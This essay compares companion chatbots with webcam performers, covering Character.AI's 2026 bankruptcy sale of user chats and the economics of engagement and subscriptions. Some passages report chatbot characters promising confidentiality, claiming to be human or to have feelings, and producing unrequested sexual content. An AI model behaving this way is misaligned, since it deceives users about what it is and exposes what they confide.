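A performer who remembers that a customer's father is ill takes that memory with them if they give up camming. They might gossip about it, and the site presumably has its own records of what the customer paid and typed, but nobody can buy what the performer remembers. A companion chatbot's memory is data on a company's servers. Character.AI's users may talk with a character for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

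In autumn 2026 the company tried to sell those exchanges along with the rest of its business. It had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under US law, Chapter 11 lets a company keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The sale covered the data of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

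Some users thought of their chats as something like therapy. They had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Other chats were sexually explicit, including some with children. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, which can give a rough location. The scores the company gave to users it had flagged as at risk were also for sale.

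Some of the chatbots had told users that their conversations would stay private. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, it said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Bryan Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The Justice Department office quoted another reply from a chatbot to a user, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay". A performer who promises confidentiality can choose to keep that promise, but the chatbot had no control over the data, and the people who did had made no such promise in the conversation.

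The company had itself promised users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the Justice Department office found the policy "ambiguous" and thought parts of it might allow the sale of some chat histories. It asked for a privacy ombudsman, who would independently advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, Oregon's attorney general announced on 18 November that the state had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale.

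The states had objected almost from the start. In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who bought the platform and its data. They wanted any buyer to respect users' decisions to opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The standard contract the company prepared for bidders in early November contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

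On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as lead bidder, and its offer would set the starting price at the auction. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's debts and obligations. In the contract signed two days later, Character.AI made several statements about users' consent and the protection of minors, but these would expire when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract also called for a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order would also protect the buyer from claims over anything the chatbots had written before the sale.

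By 23 November the group of attorneys general had grown to 42, from both parties, and it asked the court to reject these terms. It objected mainly that the buyer could use the data however it liked. The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete chats when users asked, and could resell the data or pass it to a related company without telling anyone. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy does not free a company from the laws on sensitive data, including the federal rule that companies need a parent's permission to share information about children under 13. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

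They also complained that nobody knew who was behind the bidder. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI had asked to keep its financial backer secret on commercial grounds. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the lead bidder on 24 November on condition that the company name the backer. Constantin (2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

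Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence that covers some of Character.ai's technology but not the app or the chats. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 for each US account, though it also pays for the brand, the app and the AI models.

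Character.AI disputed the states' description of the sale, writing in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would continue to run the service and needed the chats so that users could keep their characters and histories. It added that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them, and was committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

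If the final terms match that statement, the states have won much of what they asked for. But the attorneys general also objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors, and an account may now belong to an adult who opened it at 15. The statement leaves unclear what will happen to those chats. It also describes the buyer's intentions, while the states wanted duties that a court could enforce.

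As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed Judge Shannon's approval, and the court had set the hearing for 7 and 8 December. If the judge approved the sale, the company expected to close it around the end of the month. It also had a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, in reserve.

Neither result is entirely good for someone attached to a character. If his chats go to the new owner, strangers will control what he confided. If the court keeps them out of the sale, his privacy is safer, but the character may no longer remember him. The company's argument for moving the data is fair for users who want to carry on, and it works because they would lose so much by leaving.

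The new owner would also be able to alter the character or add charges, a power that worried Muldoon and Parke. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans to do either. A regular may be able to follow a favourite performer to another site, but a chatbot user can't hire the same companion elsewhere.

### Between the performer and the program

Some businesses have already taken over parts of the performer's role, often without AI. Colombian studios employ "monitors", who help performers with equipment, translation and performance. In many studios, monitors can also write to clients on a performer's behalf, according to Human Rights Watch. A customer may be watching one person while another charms him. When a studio puts a new performer on an old account, it tries to keep the previous performer's followers.

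On OnlyFans, a subscription site where performers sell pictures, videos and messages, agencies hire chatters to write to customers in a performer's name. Brendan Koerner took a job as a chatter undercover and described the work in a 2024 article for *Wired*.

Suppose a customer writes at midnight that his mother is in hospital. The chatter on duty replies and makes a note, and in the morning another chatter reads the note and asks how she is. The customer thinks the performer has remembered, although the performer may have been asleep the whole time and may never hear about his mother. The agency uses shifts so that the performer's tiredness doesn't interrupt the conversation, and it keeps what the customer says in a record that the business owns. With a few low-paid workers and a shared file, an agency can therefore do much of what supposedly makes a chatbot different.

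Agencies pay human chatters by the hour, so an agency has reason to concentrate on customers who spend a lot. Agencies can now use AI programs instead, which makes it worth answering a customer who tips $5 a month as warmly as one who tips $500. The performer still supplies the face and name, and can in principle end the arrangement.

A licensed copy needs even less of the performer's time. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie allowed a company called Forever Voices to sell conversations with an AI version of her for $1 a minute. Customers paid by the minute, as in a private show, but she didn't have to be there and many people could talk to the copy at once. It went on to produce sexual conversations that Marjorie said she had not intended. She had to rely on the company's software to enforce her limits, and it failed to do so. She could at least object in public because the copy had her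 name and voice, whereas an invented character on a companion app isn't based on a real person who could object.

Chinese "virtual lovers" are almost the reverse of a licensed copy, because a real person does the work but the customer doesn't see their face. Customers pay a stranger to text or call them as a boyfriend or girlfriend for a fixed period. In a 2020 article, Chris Tan and Zhiwei Xu studied men who do this work. The trade is evidence that people will pay for affectionate messages from someone they have never seen, which is much of what a companion chatbot provides. But a virtual lover has to sleep, can get fed up with a customer and may stop answering when the paid time runs out.

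A companion chatbot's messages can also come from a hidden human worker. In December 2025 Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker, wrote about impersonating an AI companion in an essay for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which people who do data work for AI companies investigate their own jobs. The essay is one worker's account, so it can't establish how common the practice is. Where it happens, the seemingly tireless companion depends on workers who get tired, and users who confide in it because they think no human will read their messages are mistaken.

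Asking the companion whether it's human isn't a reliable way to find out. In November 2026, two characters on Character.AI answered yes to that question, according to Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so the user could hardly have been fooled, but the other's answer wasn't so obviously part of a role. A customer who stays with an OnlyFans performer because "she" remembers his mother might leave if he learned about the chatters, and a chatbot user who thought he was talking only to a machine might also leave if he learned that someone like Asia was typing the replies.

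## The view that the comparison misleads

Some people reject the comparison with camming because they think it gets the chatbot business wrong, and others because they think it is unfair to performers. Not all of these critics want to defend chatbots. The comparison may also be wrong about the customers, who might stay with a companion chatbot because its company is good for them.

### When an extra minute earns nothing

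Subscribers on a flat fee pay the same however much they talk, while every reply adds to the company's computing costs. The company should therefore prefer subscribers who talk less, just as a gym profits from members who rarely turn up.

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and its chief executive at the time, made a similar argument at a conference in July 2023. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reports her saying that because Replika made its money from subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement. She accused some competitors of trying to keep people on their apps for as long as possible, which she called "really dangerous".

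The company still gains from attachment, because an attached subscriber is less likely to cancel. Its most profitable subscriber would be someone who is devoted to a character but rarely writes to it. Such people are probably rare, since attachment mostly grows through talking, so the company may have to pay for a lot of conversation to build it. Free users' messages also cost the company money, and they earn nothing unless some of those users start paying.

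Kuyda's complaint about her competitors also weakens her argument. Subscriptions are common among companion apps, so if she was right about them, some companies that charge a flat fee were probably chasing engagement anyway. The objection also doesn't apply to credits, metered calls or advertising.

### Camming as a fair exchange

Scholars of sex work also have reason to object, because the comparison treats camming as a known case of manipulation, while many performers describe it as an honest trade between adults. In an article for The Conversation, Angela Jones reports that 56.2% of the workers in a study of camming said they were not motivated by money alone. Some had an illness or disability that made other jobs difficult, or had faced discrimination elsewhere. One performer, whom Jones calls Halona, described online sex work as "the job I feel least exploited for my labor".

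Performers told Jones that they enjoyed getting to know people and connecting deeply with particular clients. Jones thinks sociologists should take such pleasure seriously. As Chan explains in *Book Review* (2021), Jones reverses the usual question by asking why so much other work isn't pleasurable.

*Motivation of sex workers who provide camming services to engage in sex*, by Kelberga and Martinsone, studies performers on a site for kinks and fetishes. Pay ranked sixth among the performers' reasons for having sex with clients, behind pleasure, physical attraction, new experiences, love and commitment, and self-esteem. It would probably have ranked higher if they had been asked instead why they took the job.

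Performers also point to how customers benefit. DeLacey (2024), in *The struggle with stigma in sex work*, interviewed 23 webcam performers in the United States and Canada, many of whom thought they provided an important service. One said her shows gave people a safe place to explore fantasies they had probably had all their lives. DeLacey contacted over 250 people, so those who agreed to talk may have liked the job more than most. None of them worked in a studio. DeLacey also interprets their emphasis on the benefits as a way of coping with stigma, though they could still be sincere.

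Jones doesn't present the industry as fair to everyone. Median earnings in the study were $1,000 a month, while the few who made $10,000 were almost all young, thin, white cisgender women. In an earlier article, *I get paid to have orgasms* (2016), Jones argues that performers play down the dangers of the work so that they can enjoy it more. The argument for a fair exchange applies to performers who can say no and customers who know what they are buying, so it can't cover the Colombian studio workers who felt unable to refuse.

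Most customers presumably know that the performer is at work, but they may still misread the relationship. *Beyond the Transaction* (Balzarini, Himes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 544 paying members and 199 performers on LiveJasmin, who were each asked about the person they had dealt with longest on the site. Members reported more intimacy and satisfaction than performers did, but the two groups were equally committed to keeping the relationship going. *Psychologists studied adult webcam interactions and found a surprising relationship dynamic* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Balzarini's conclusion that these relationships are "not simply transactional".

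The survey supports the scholars who think payment and affection can go together. But the researchers recruited members and performers separately, so they couldn't tell whether a committed member's performer felt the same. More committed members also planned to spend somewhat more (a correlation of 0.29), which fits the argument that attachment is profitable, though a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

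Performers don't tell customers everything, either. Chan notes that some present themselves as younger than they are, or as bisexual or single, to attract more customers. A man who wrongly believes that the performer he is paying to talk to is single knows the price and that the performer is working, but the performer's being single may matter a great deal to him. Bernstein's concept of bounded authenticity seems to allow some pretence, provided the customer understands the limits of the connection.

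### Camming as an insult

Performers may also resent it when people use their work as shorthand for manipulation. In an essay for The Society Pages, the online sex worker Jessie Sage wrote about No Simp September, a 2020 Reddit campaign that urged men not to give online sex workers money for a month. One of Sage's colleagues, Princess Berpl, described the accusation behind it as "preying on their desire to have a connection with women". Sage thinks the campaigners were blaming sex workers for their own shame and sense of entitlement, though she admits she wants to get paid.

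Sage, Jones and DeLacey were not writing about chatbots, but a critic who condemns a chatbot by likening it to camming repeats the same accusation and assumes that performers prey on lonely men. That reputation harms performers. One of DeLacey's interviewees knew many performers whose banks had closed their accounts without notice. Another expected to lose her other business if people in her conservative community found out.

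Critics can answer that the comparison concerns how sellers earn money, not whether performers are honest. A therapist who charges by the hour also earns more when clients keep coming, and few therapists would take offence at hearing this. Critics could therefore have used therapy as their example. They have a fair reason to prefer camming, because therapists have a professional duty to stop when treatment no longer helps, while camming sites and companion apps sell company for its own sake. But a critic who chooses camming because it sounds seedy is relying on stigma to make the case.

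### Whether a chatbot can deal honestly

If camming is fair when both sides know the terms, a companion chatbot might be fair on the same basis. Its user would need to know that he is talking to a program, what he is paying for and what the company can do later. Kuyda thinks Replika passes at least part of this test. "It tells you it's an AI," she tells Rödder in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. She adds that a companion doesn't have to be human, since people have deep relationships with dogs and cats.

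Other apps may be less clear. In *How Deep is Your Love?*, Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis (2026) describe a week they spent testing AI girlfriend apps in January 2025. When Pandelakis told a Kindroid character called Victor that he was paying for the service, the reply included "I'm a person with feelings and boundaries." The character also threatened to block him, which the apps could not do.

Victor's profile called him a "rebellious maverick", and Pandelakis had just insulted him, so the reply suited the role. The researchers suggest that denying the payment might be the service they were paying for, since some clients of sex workers also want to forget that they are paying. Someone who recognises such a pretence is no more deceived by it than an audience is by a play.

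A chatbot that says it loves its user is a harder case. When a performer says this, they may mean it fully, partly or not at all, and the customer can compare it with what the performer does, such as staying to talk after the paid time runs out. A chatbot's user has much less evidence to judge by. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of how people discuss AI companions on YouTube, cites research that found a chatbot's predictability eases people's fear of abandonment but makes the bond less authentic, because a machine can't genuinely choose to stay or leave.

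A chatbot's "I love you" meets the standard about as well as a performer's flattery does if the user takes it as part of a story he has paid for. If he takes it as a report of a feeling, he is probably mistaken about what he is buying, and the company has little reason to correct him.

Even a user who understands the fiction may not know the other terms. Čupková and her co-authors write that "Consent becomes ambient", because people opt in by logging in without knowing what they have agreed to. A therapist character on the app Nastia gave Čupková ordinary advice, then answered a request for a selfie with a nude picture. A character can also promise confidentiality that only the company could provide, as the Character.AI sale showed. A chatbot could probably meet the standard if its company plainly stated the price, the fiction and its own powers, and if the character didn't contradict them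 in conversation.

### Staying because it helps

Users of companion apps average over ten times as many sessions a month as users of general assistants, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming*. People also spend many hours with good friends, so heavy use is not necessarily a sign of manipulation, though critics may see it as one.

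Sara Megan Kay told Axios that she started using Replika while in a relationship with an alcoholic man, when she spent much of her time waiting for him to want her company. The chatbot made her realise that she had been "settling big time", and she is now in a relationship with a different person. It seems to have raised her standards for human relationships, whereas Muldoon and Parke worry that chatbots make those relationships harder. Another user, who asked Axios to call her Rainy, had 23 companions on an app called Nomi. She still went out with friends, and said, "I just watch less television". Both women were enthusiasts, so their accounts show that heavy use can be part of a good life, but not how often it is.

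Companies say they want to help people rather than hold their attention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. In her TED talk *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda calls for companions that aim at human flourishing instead of clicks and screen time. In 2023 she said Replika tried to monitor whether users felt happier or less lonely after a conversation, and nudged them to go out and meet people.

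These aims still leave companies plenty of room to seek engagement. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes they will "subscribe for the long haul". Coming back every day is a form of engagement, even if the visits are short. Users can also often tell when ChatGPT, a general assistant, has done its job, but it is much harder to tell when a conversation with a companion is finished.

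A better test would be whether a company has ever rejected a change that kept people coming back but did them no good. OpenAI's post comes closest to an example when it mentions that the company withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI says it is now improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

Kuyda seems less troubled by this distinction. When Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy might tie users more closely to Replika, she agreed, saying, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" One could answer that what makes someone feel better tonight may not be what he would choose on reflection.

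### What people choose and what they endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party eats nearly all of them, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would probably be fine. The host can't tell what the guest wants just from how much he eats.

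The paper models a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it, while system 2 thinks ahead. The paper treats system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but any item that appeals to system 1 then keeps the user there for the next one. System 2 can leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

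Kleinberg and his co-authors had posts and videos in mind, but the idea also applies to messages. Suppose each message from a companion is worth 2 points to a user while he still wants to talk, and nothing after that. Spending the same time on something else would be worth 1 point. The table compares three invented versions of the chatbot.

| Version | Messages he wants, on average | Extra messages on impulse | Total the company sees | Net benefit to him |
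|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Better conversation | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

In the version that is harder to stop, each message has a 90% chance of drawing him into another even when he has had enough. This adds nine unwanted messages on average, and with each one he loses the point he could have gained elsewhere. The company sees the same 19 messages as it would if the conversation had improved.

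In the paper's model, q is the chance that the user still wants to continue after an item, p is the chance that the item hooks system 1, v is the average value of an item, and W is the value of doing something else. An average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items, and its expected benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). Raising either p or q makes the session longer, but raising p alone makes the user worse off.

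If the chatbot drew him into more than ten unwanted messages on average, a visit would do him more harm than good. In the model, he foresees this and stops using the app. A company that kept making the chatbot harder to stop using because this lengthened sessions would therefore leave him with no benefit just before he quit. This could happen even if the company wanted only to make him happy, since the model assumes no profit motive.

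The model supports the objection that long use doesn't prove manipulation, but it also implies that long use doesn't prove benefit, and that a company's good intentions won't protect users if it judges success by how long they stay. Returning is somewhat better evidence of benefit than staying, because system 2 decides whether to visit, but the user in the example would return whether he expected to gain 1 point or 19. The benefit also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Rainy loses little if an hour with it replaces television, and would lose more if it replaced time with her friends.

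This theory is about browsing, and it doesn't account for the attachment that builds up over many conversations with a companion, because it assumes that past use doesn't change what the user wants. People may also open an app on impulse. To find out whether a companion is more like chips or salad, researchers would have to ask users later whether they were glad of the time they spent, and compare them with people who spent the time differently.

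### Where the three views part

The views differ first on how chatbot companies make money. If the companies earn more when people talk for longer, their incentive is close to the one in a private show billed by the minute. If they earn more only when people keep subscribing, the comparison has to rest on attachment, and if neither time nor attachment brings in money, there is little to compare.

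They also disagree about whether companies design and train chatbots to keep people talking, or merely could. This matters most to those who think a trained model can be better than a performer at keeping a customer talking. A company that tests small changes on thousands of users might be learning how to make conversations better or harder to end.

People who think the comparison misleads would also expect many of the heaviest users to be better off, and to say so later. Critics would expect more of them to end up lonelier, poorer or unable to stop, including some who enjoyed every conversation.

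The views also point towards different remedies. If the problem is the incentive, regulators might start with how companies charge. If it is the trained model's ability to keep people talking, changing how companies charge won't be enough, and regulators would need rules about what companies may train and test for. Someone who thinks paid companionship can be a fair exchange might ask only that companies state the terms honestly, and otherwise let adults decide how long to stay.

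## Does more time bring companion companies more money?

A longer private show on a camming site brings in more money. Longer conversations with a companion chatbot raise the company's computing costs, but whether they also raise its income depends on how it charges.

Suppose a user talks to a companion for *T* minutes in a month, and each minute costs the company *k* in computing. The company's profit from that user, before salaries and other overheads, depends on the price.

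| How the company charges | Profit from one user in a month | Effect of one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| Metered price of *p* per minute | (*p* − *k*)*T* | Adds *p* − *k*, a gain if the price covers the computing |
| Advertising that earns *a* per minute | (*a* − *k*)*T* | Adds *a* − *k*, which may be a gain or a loss |
| Flat fee of *F* per month | *F* − *kT* | Costs the company *k* |

The bottom row expresses the objection that a flat fee gives a company no reason to draw conversations out. But the formula covers only one month, and a subscriber who stays for a year pays twelve times. If a share *c* of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for about 1/*c* months. Multiplying the monthly profit by that length of time gives the subscriber's lifetime value, the total profit the company can expect from him:

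lifetime value ≈ (*F* − *kT*) / *c*

When a subscriber talks more, *kT* rises and he is worth less to the company. If talking more also makes him more attached, he is less likely to cancel, so *c* falls and he is worth more. Either effect can be larger.

### A light user and a heavy user

In an invented example, an app charges $10 a month. Light users talk to their companions for 20 minutes a day, and 20% of them cancel each month, so they stay for five months on average. Heavy users talk for two hours a day and are more attached. Each month 8% of them cancel, so they stay for twelve and a half months on average.

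| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per month | 600 | 3,600 |
| Monthly churn | 20% | 8% |
| Monthly profit if computing costs 0.1 cents a minute | $9.40 | $6.40 |
| Lifetime value at that cost | $47 | $80 |
| Monthly profit if computing costs 0.25 cents a minute | $8.50 | $1.00 |
| Lifetime value at that cost | $42.50 | $12.50 |

When computing costs 0.1 cents a minute, the heavy user is worth $33 more than the light one because he stays subscribed much longer. At 0.25 cents, his conversations use up nine-tenths of his fee, and the light user is worth more. The two are worth the same at about 0.18 cents. Under a flat fee, attachment can therefore raise or lower a user's value to the company, depending on differences of a fraction of a cent per minute in computing costs.

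Other costs change this threshold. If an app store keeps 30% of the fee, the company receives $7, and the light user becomes the more profitable customer once computing costs more than 0.125 cents a minute.

Marketing costs make long stays more important. If the company spends $60 on advertising for each new subscriber and computing costs 0.1 cents a minute, it loses $13 on the light user, who leaves after five months, and makes $20 on the heavy one.

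The example doesn't show that talking more makes the heavy user stay. He may both talk a lot and stay because he already likes the character or because he is lonely. If so, persuading the light user to talk for two hours a day would raise the company's costs without making him stay any longer.

### What Character.AI earned and spent

Companion companies rarely publish the numbers these formulas need, but Character.AI had to reveal some of them when it went bankrupt. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration on 13 October 2026, the day after the company filed. Rijo (2026) quotes the main figures in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. In August the company took in $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It was still losing between $8 million and $9 million a month.

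Computing made up 45% of Character.AI's costs. The company spent $56.1 million on it from January to August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report on the declaration. That averages about $7 million a month, more than the company earned in its best month. Salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million over the same eight months. Character.AI also blamed its legal costs, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them.

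August's revenue was 44 cents for each of the service's roughly 12 million monthly users, and the average monthly computing bill was 58 cents per user. If all 12 million used the service for the reported two hours a day, computing cost about 0.016 cents per minute of use.

The real cost per minute was probably higher, because the two-hour average may cover only the days when people opened the app. If only a quarter of monthly users were active on a typical day, computing cost about 0.065 cents a minute. Rijo also points out that the average may date from before Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

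Even that is well below the 0.18 cents at which the heavy user in the example loses his advantage. The cost would have reached 0.18 cents only if Character.AI's monthly users had averaged as little as about 11 minutes a day. So a devoted subscriber was probably profitable. At these costs, someone who paid $9.99 a month and talked for two hours a day used between 58 cents and about $2.30 of computing a month.

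Most of the losses came from people who didn't subscribe. August's subscription revenue equals what about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of monthly users, would pay at full price. That leaves over 11.7 million others, who each brought in about 21 cents in advertising. If they talked as much as subscribers, each cost about 58 cents in computing. Even if subscribers had talked five times as much as everyone else, free users' computing would have cost about two and a half times what advertising earned. In the formula, *a* was smaller than *k*, so on average the company lost money on each minute of free conversation.

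One more minute could have cost the company less than the average minute, because some of the computing bill may have paid for training models or for chips it had reserved whether or not anybody used them. August's bill may also have been lower than earlier ones, since the company was cutting costs. But that bill would have had to be almost two-thirds below the average for advertising to cover it.

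Character.AI still had reason to want free users, because some would later subscribe. With the example's churn of 8%, a subscriber who paid $9.99 and used 58 cents of computing a month would be worth about $118. About one free user in 320 would have to subscribe each month to cover the losses on the rest.

Heavy use may also have helped Character.AI raise money. Investors who backed the company in 2023 valued it at $1 billion. In January 2024, subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million, while computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year. A start-up that loses money on each minute of conversation may still want people to talk for longer, because long conversations help persuade investors that profits will come later. Camming performers, and camming sites that earn their money from commission, gain little from a customer who stays for hours and never pays.

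### Making free conversations pay

Character.AI tried to cut its costs and earn more from use. It moved to cheaper chips and stopped developing its own models from scratch. Instead, it adapted open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to run. Its average monthly computing bill fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026.

It also launched advertising inside the app in mid-2025, so that an extra hour of free conversation brought in some revenue. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, perhaps helped by a revenue-sharing deal the company signed with an advertising provider in March. Advertising revenue would have had to nearly triple from there to cover the average free user's computing costs.

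In early 2026 Character.AI added in-app purchases, which also tie income to use if people buy more as they talk more. These can't have earned much as a separate source of income by August, because subscriptions and advertising add up to the whole $5.3 million.

Meanwhile, Character.AI tightened its usage limits, moved people to cheaper models and showed them more advertisements, according to *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026). A limit can make some users pay to get past it, but a company that profited from every free minute would have little reason to impose one. This is fairly good evidence that Character.AI wanted more of users' time only when that time was profitable.

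The formula for lifetime value also assumes that the company stays in business. According to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI kept charging subscribers when it filed for bankruptcy but warned that it would shut the platform down if it received no workable bid. The winning bidder presumably expects to run the service more cheaply or earn more from each user.

CHAI, a rival app on which people create characters and talk to them, said in a press release that it had tested how often to show an advertisement when a user "rerolls", or asks the chatbot for a different reply to the same message (CHAI, 2025). Each reroll adds to the company's computing costs, and the advertisement covers them. The company can also earn a little when the chatbot's first reply disappoints the user.

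CHAI said that these tests, together with a new sign-up process and free trials of its more expensive plan, had raised the number of monthly subscribers by 10%. If paying removes the advertisements, each advertisement can bring in money and also push an irritated user towards subscribing.

### When revenue and screen time rise together

Other companies grew despite Character.AI's losses. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

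CHAI reports especially fast growth. It says its annual recurring revenue, a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, rose from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $30 million that April and $58 million by the end of the year. In July 2026, CHAI (2026) announced that it was making over $100 million a year with a team of about 15. Its recruiting page gives a lower figure, $87 million, which may be older. Character.AI's August revenue, scaled up the same way, would be about $64 million a year.

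The same recruiting page, where CHAI claims 2 million daily users, implies that the company earns about $3.60 to $4.20 a month from each. Character.AI's 44 cents was for each monthly user, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if Character.AI had only 3 million daily users, it earned less than half as much from each as CHAI did.

CHAI also gives some direct evidence on time and money. In November 2025 it began research on larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime". The next month it began using a much larger model, and CHAI says revenue and screen time then both rose by 25%. If so, revenue per minute stayed the same, much as it would under metered billing.

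One upgrade is weak evidence, though. The company was also spending heavily on marketing, and new users would have raised both numbers without anyone talking for longer. Larger models also usually cost more to run, so profit may have risen by less than revenue, or fallen. CHAI doesn't say what it spends on computing. It lists 5,000 graphics chips, which would cost about $44 million a year to rent at an illustrative price of $1 an hour each, or the whole $87 million at $2 an hour.

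CHAI (2026) said in February that it had concentrated on attracting "high-value, highly engaged users" and expected to recover the cost of winning a customer in less than a year. In the invented example, with computing at 0.1 cents a minute, the heavy user would repay $60 of marketing in a little over nine months, and the average light user would leave before repaying it. CHAI also trains its models to increase engagement, which suggests that it expects users' time to bring in revenue as well as add costs.

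### Charging for closeness

A company can also charge for progress in the relationship. In Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app, users create a version of themselves, furnish a home, and meet AI characters in different places. *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains how the app's two currencies work.

Users spend coins on food, clothes and other gifts. Feeding a character, giving it presents and continuing to talk with it all raise its level of intimacy with the user. Higher levels unlock more of the relationship, such as hugging, kissing and raising a child together. Hearts unlock new chapters of a story and certain interactions. Users can earn coins through tasks and games, but they get only a few hearts free and have to buy the rest. Three subscriptions also speed up the relationship, and the more expensive ones include extra hearts,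 a better model and more voice messages.

A user who wants to reach the next level can chat for days or buy gifts to get there sooner. The company earns more if he buys gifts, even though he may spend less time in the app. Its income depends more on how badly he wants the relationship to progress than on how long he stays.

This resembles tipping on a camming site, except that a gift in Enjoy-AI Town raises the intimacy score, while a performer may grow no fonder of a customer who tips $200. A customer who wants to be closer to a character can see how much higher the score needs to be and buy enough gifts to raise it.

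The app took in $3.01 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, mostly in the United States, compared with about $91,000 a month a year earlier. These figures are from an app-data firm and cover sales, not profit. The later figure came after an August update that made coins harder to get for free. Before the update, some players had been earning 500 to 800 coins a day from a puzzle game inside the app. Afterwards, they said, even long sessions might not earn enough to be useful.

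The timing of the revenue growth doesn't fit well with the idea that squeezing free users made them pay. Revenue barely moved at first, from $533,000 in August to $541,000 in September, and reached $725,000 in October. The big jump came in November, when downloads rose by 74%. The change to coins evidently didn't prevent growth, but an influx of new users probably explains more of it than the change does.

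We also can't be sure that people were paying out of attachment. Users complained that characters forgot what had happened between them, or made up events and argued that they were true. Some of the spending may have less to do with love for any character than with the game, in which a player can start as a tramp and become a billionaire.

### What a running meter does to the customer

CarynAI, an AI copy of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, charged $1 a minute. It took in $71,610 in its first week of testing in May 2023, Alexandra Sternlicht reported in *Fortune*. It had a little over 1,000 customers, so they bought around 70 minutes each on average. Marjorie thought it might eventually make $5 million a month from 20,000 fans. That would average $250 a month per fan, or just over eight minutes a day.

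CarynAI didn't last long enough to show whether people would keep paying. The service went offline in October 2023, after police arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices, the company that ran it. Marjorie then sold the rights to another start-up, BanterAI, which offered a tamer version, and she ended that one in early 2024, according to The Conversation. The original service closed for reasons unrelated to its price, so its closure isn't evidence that $1 a minute was too much.

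Still, the high price per minute that gives the company a reason to keep a customer also gives him a reason to leave. A CarynAI user could save a dollar by saying goodnight a minute sooner. Economists have found that people often dislike paying by use, and they call it flat-rate bias when someone chooses a fixed fee even though paying by use would cost less.

Anja Lambrecht and Bernd Skiera studied the bias toward flat rates among an internet provider's customers in *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (2006). They traced it partly to customers who overestimated their usage or wanted to avoid surprises in their bills, and partly to the "taxi meter effect", in which people enjoy a ride less because they can see the fare going up. Customers who overpaid for a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave, so the provider could profit from their mistake for a long time.

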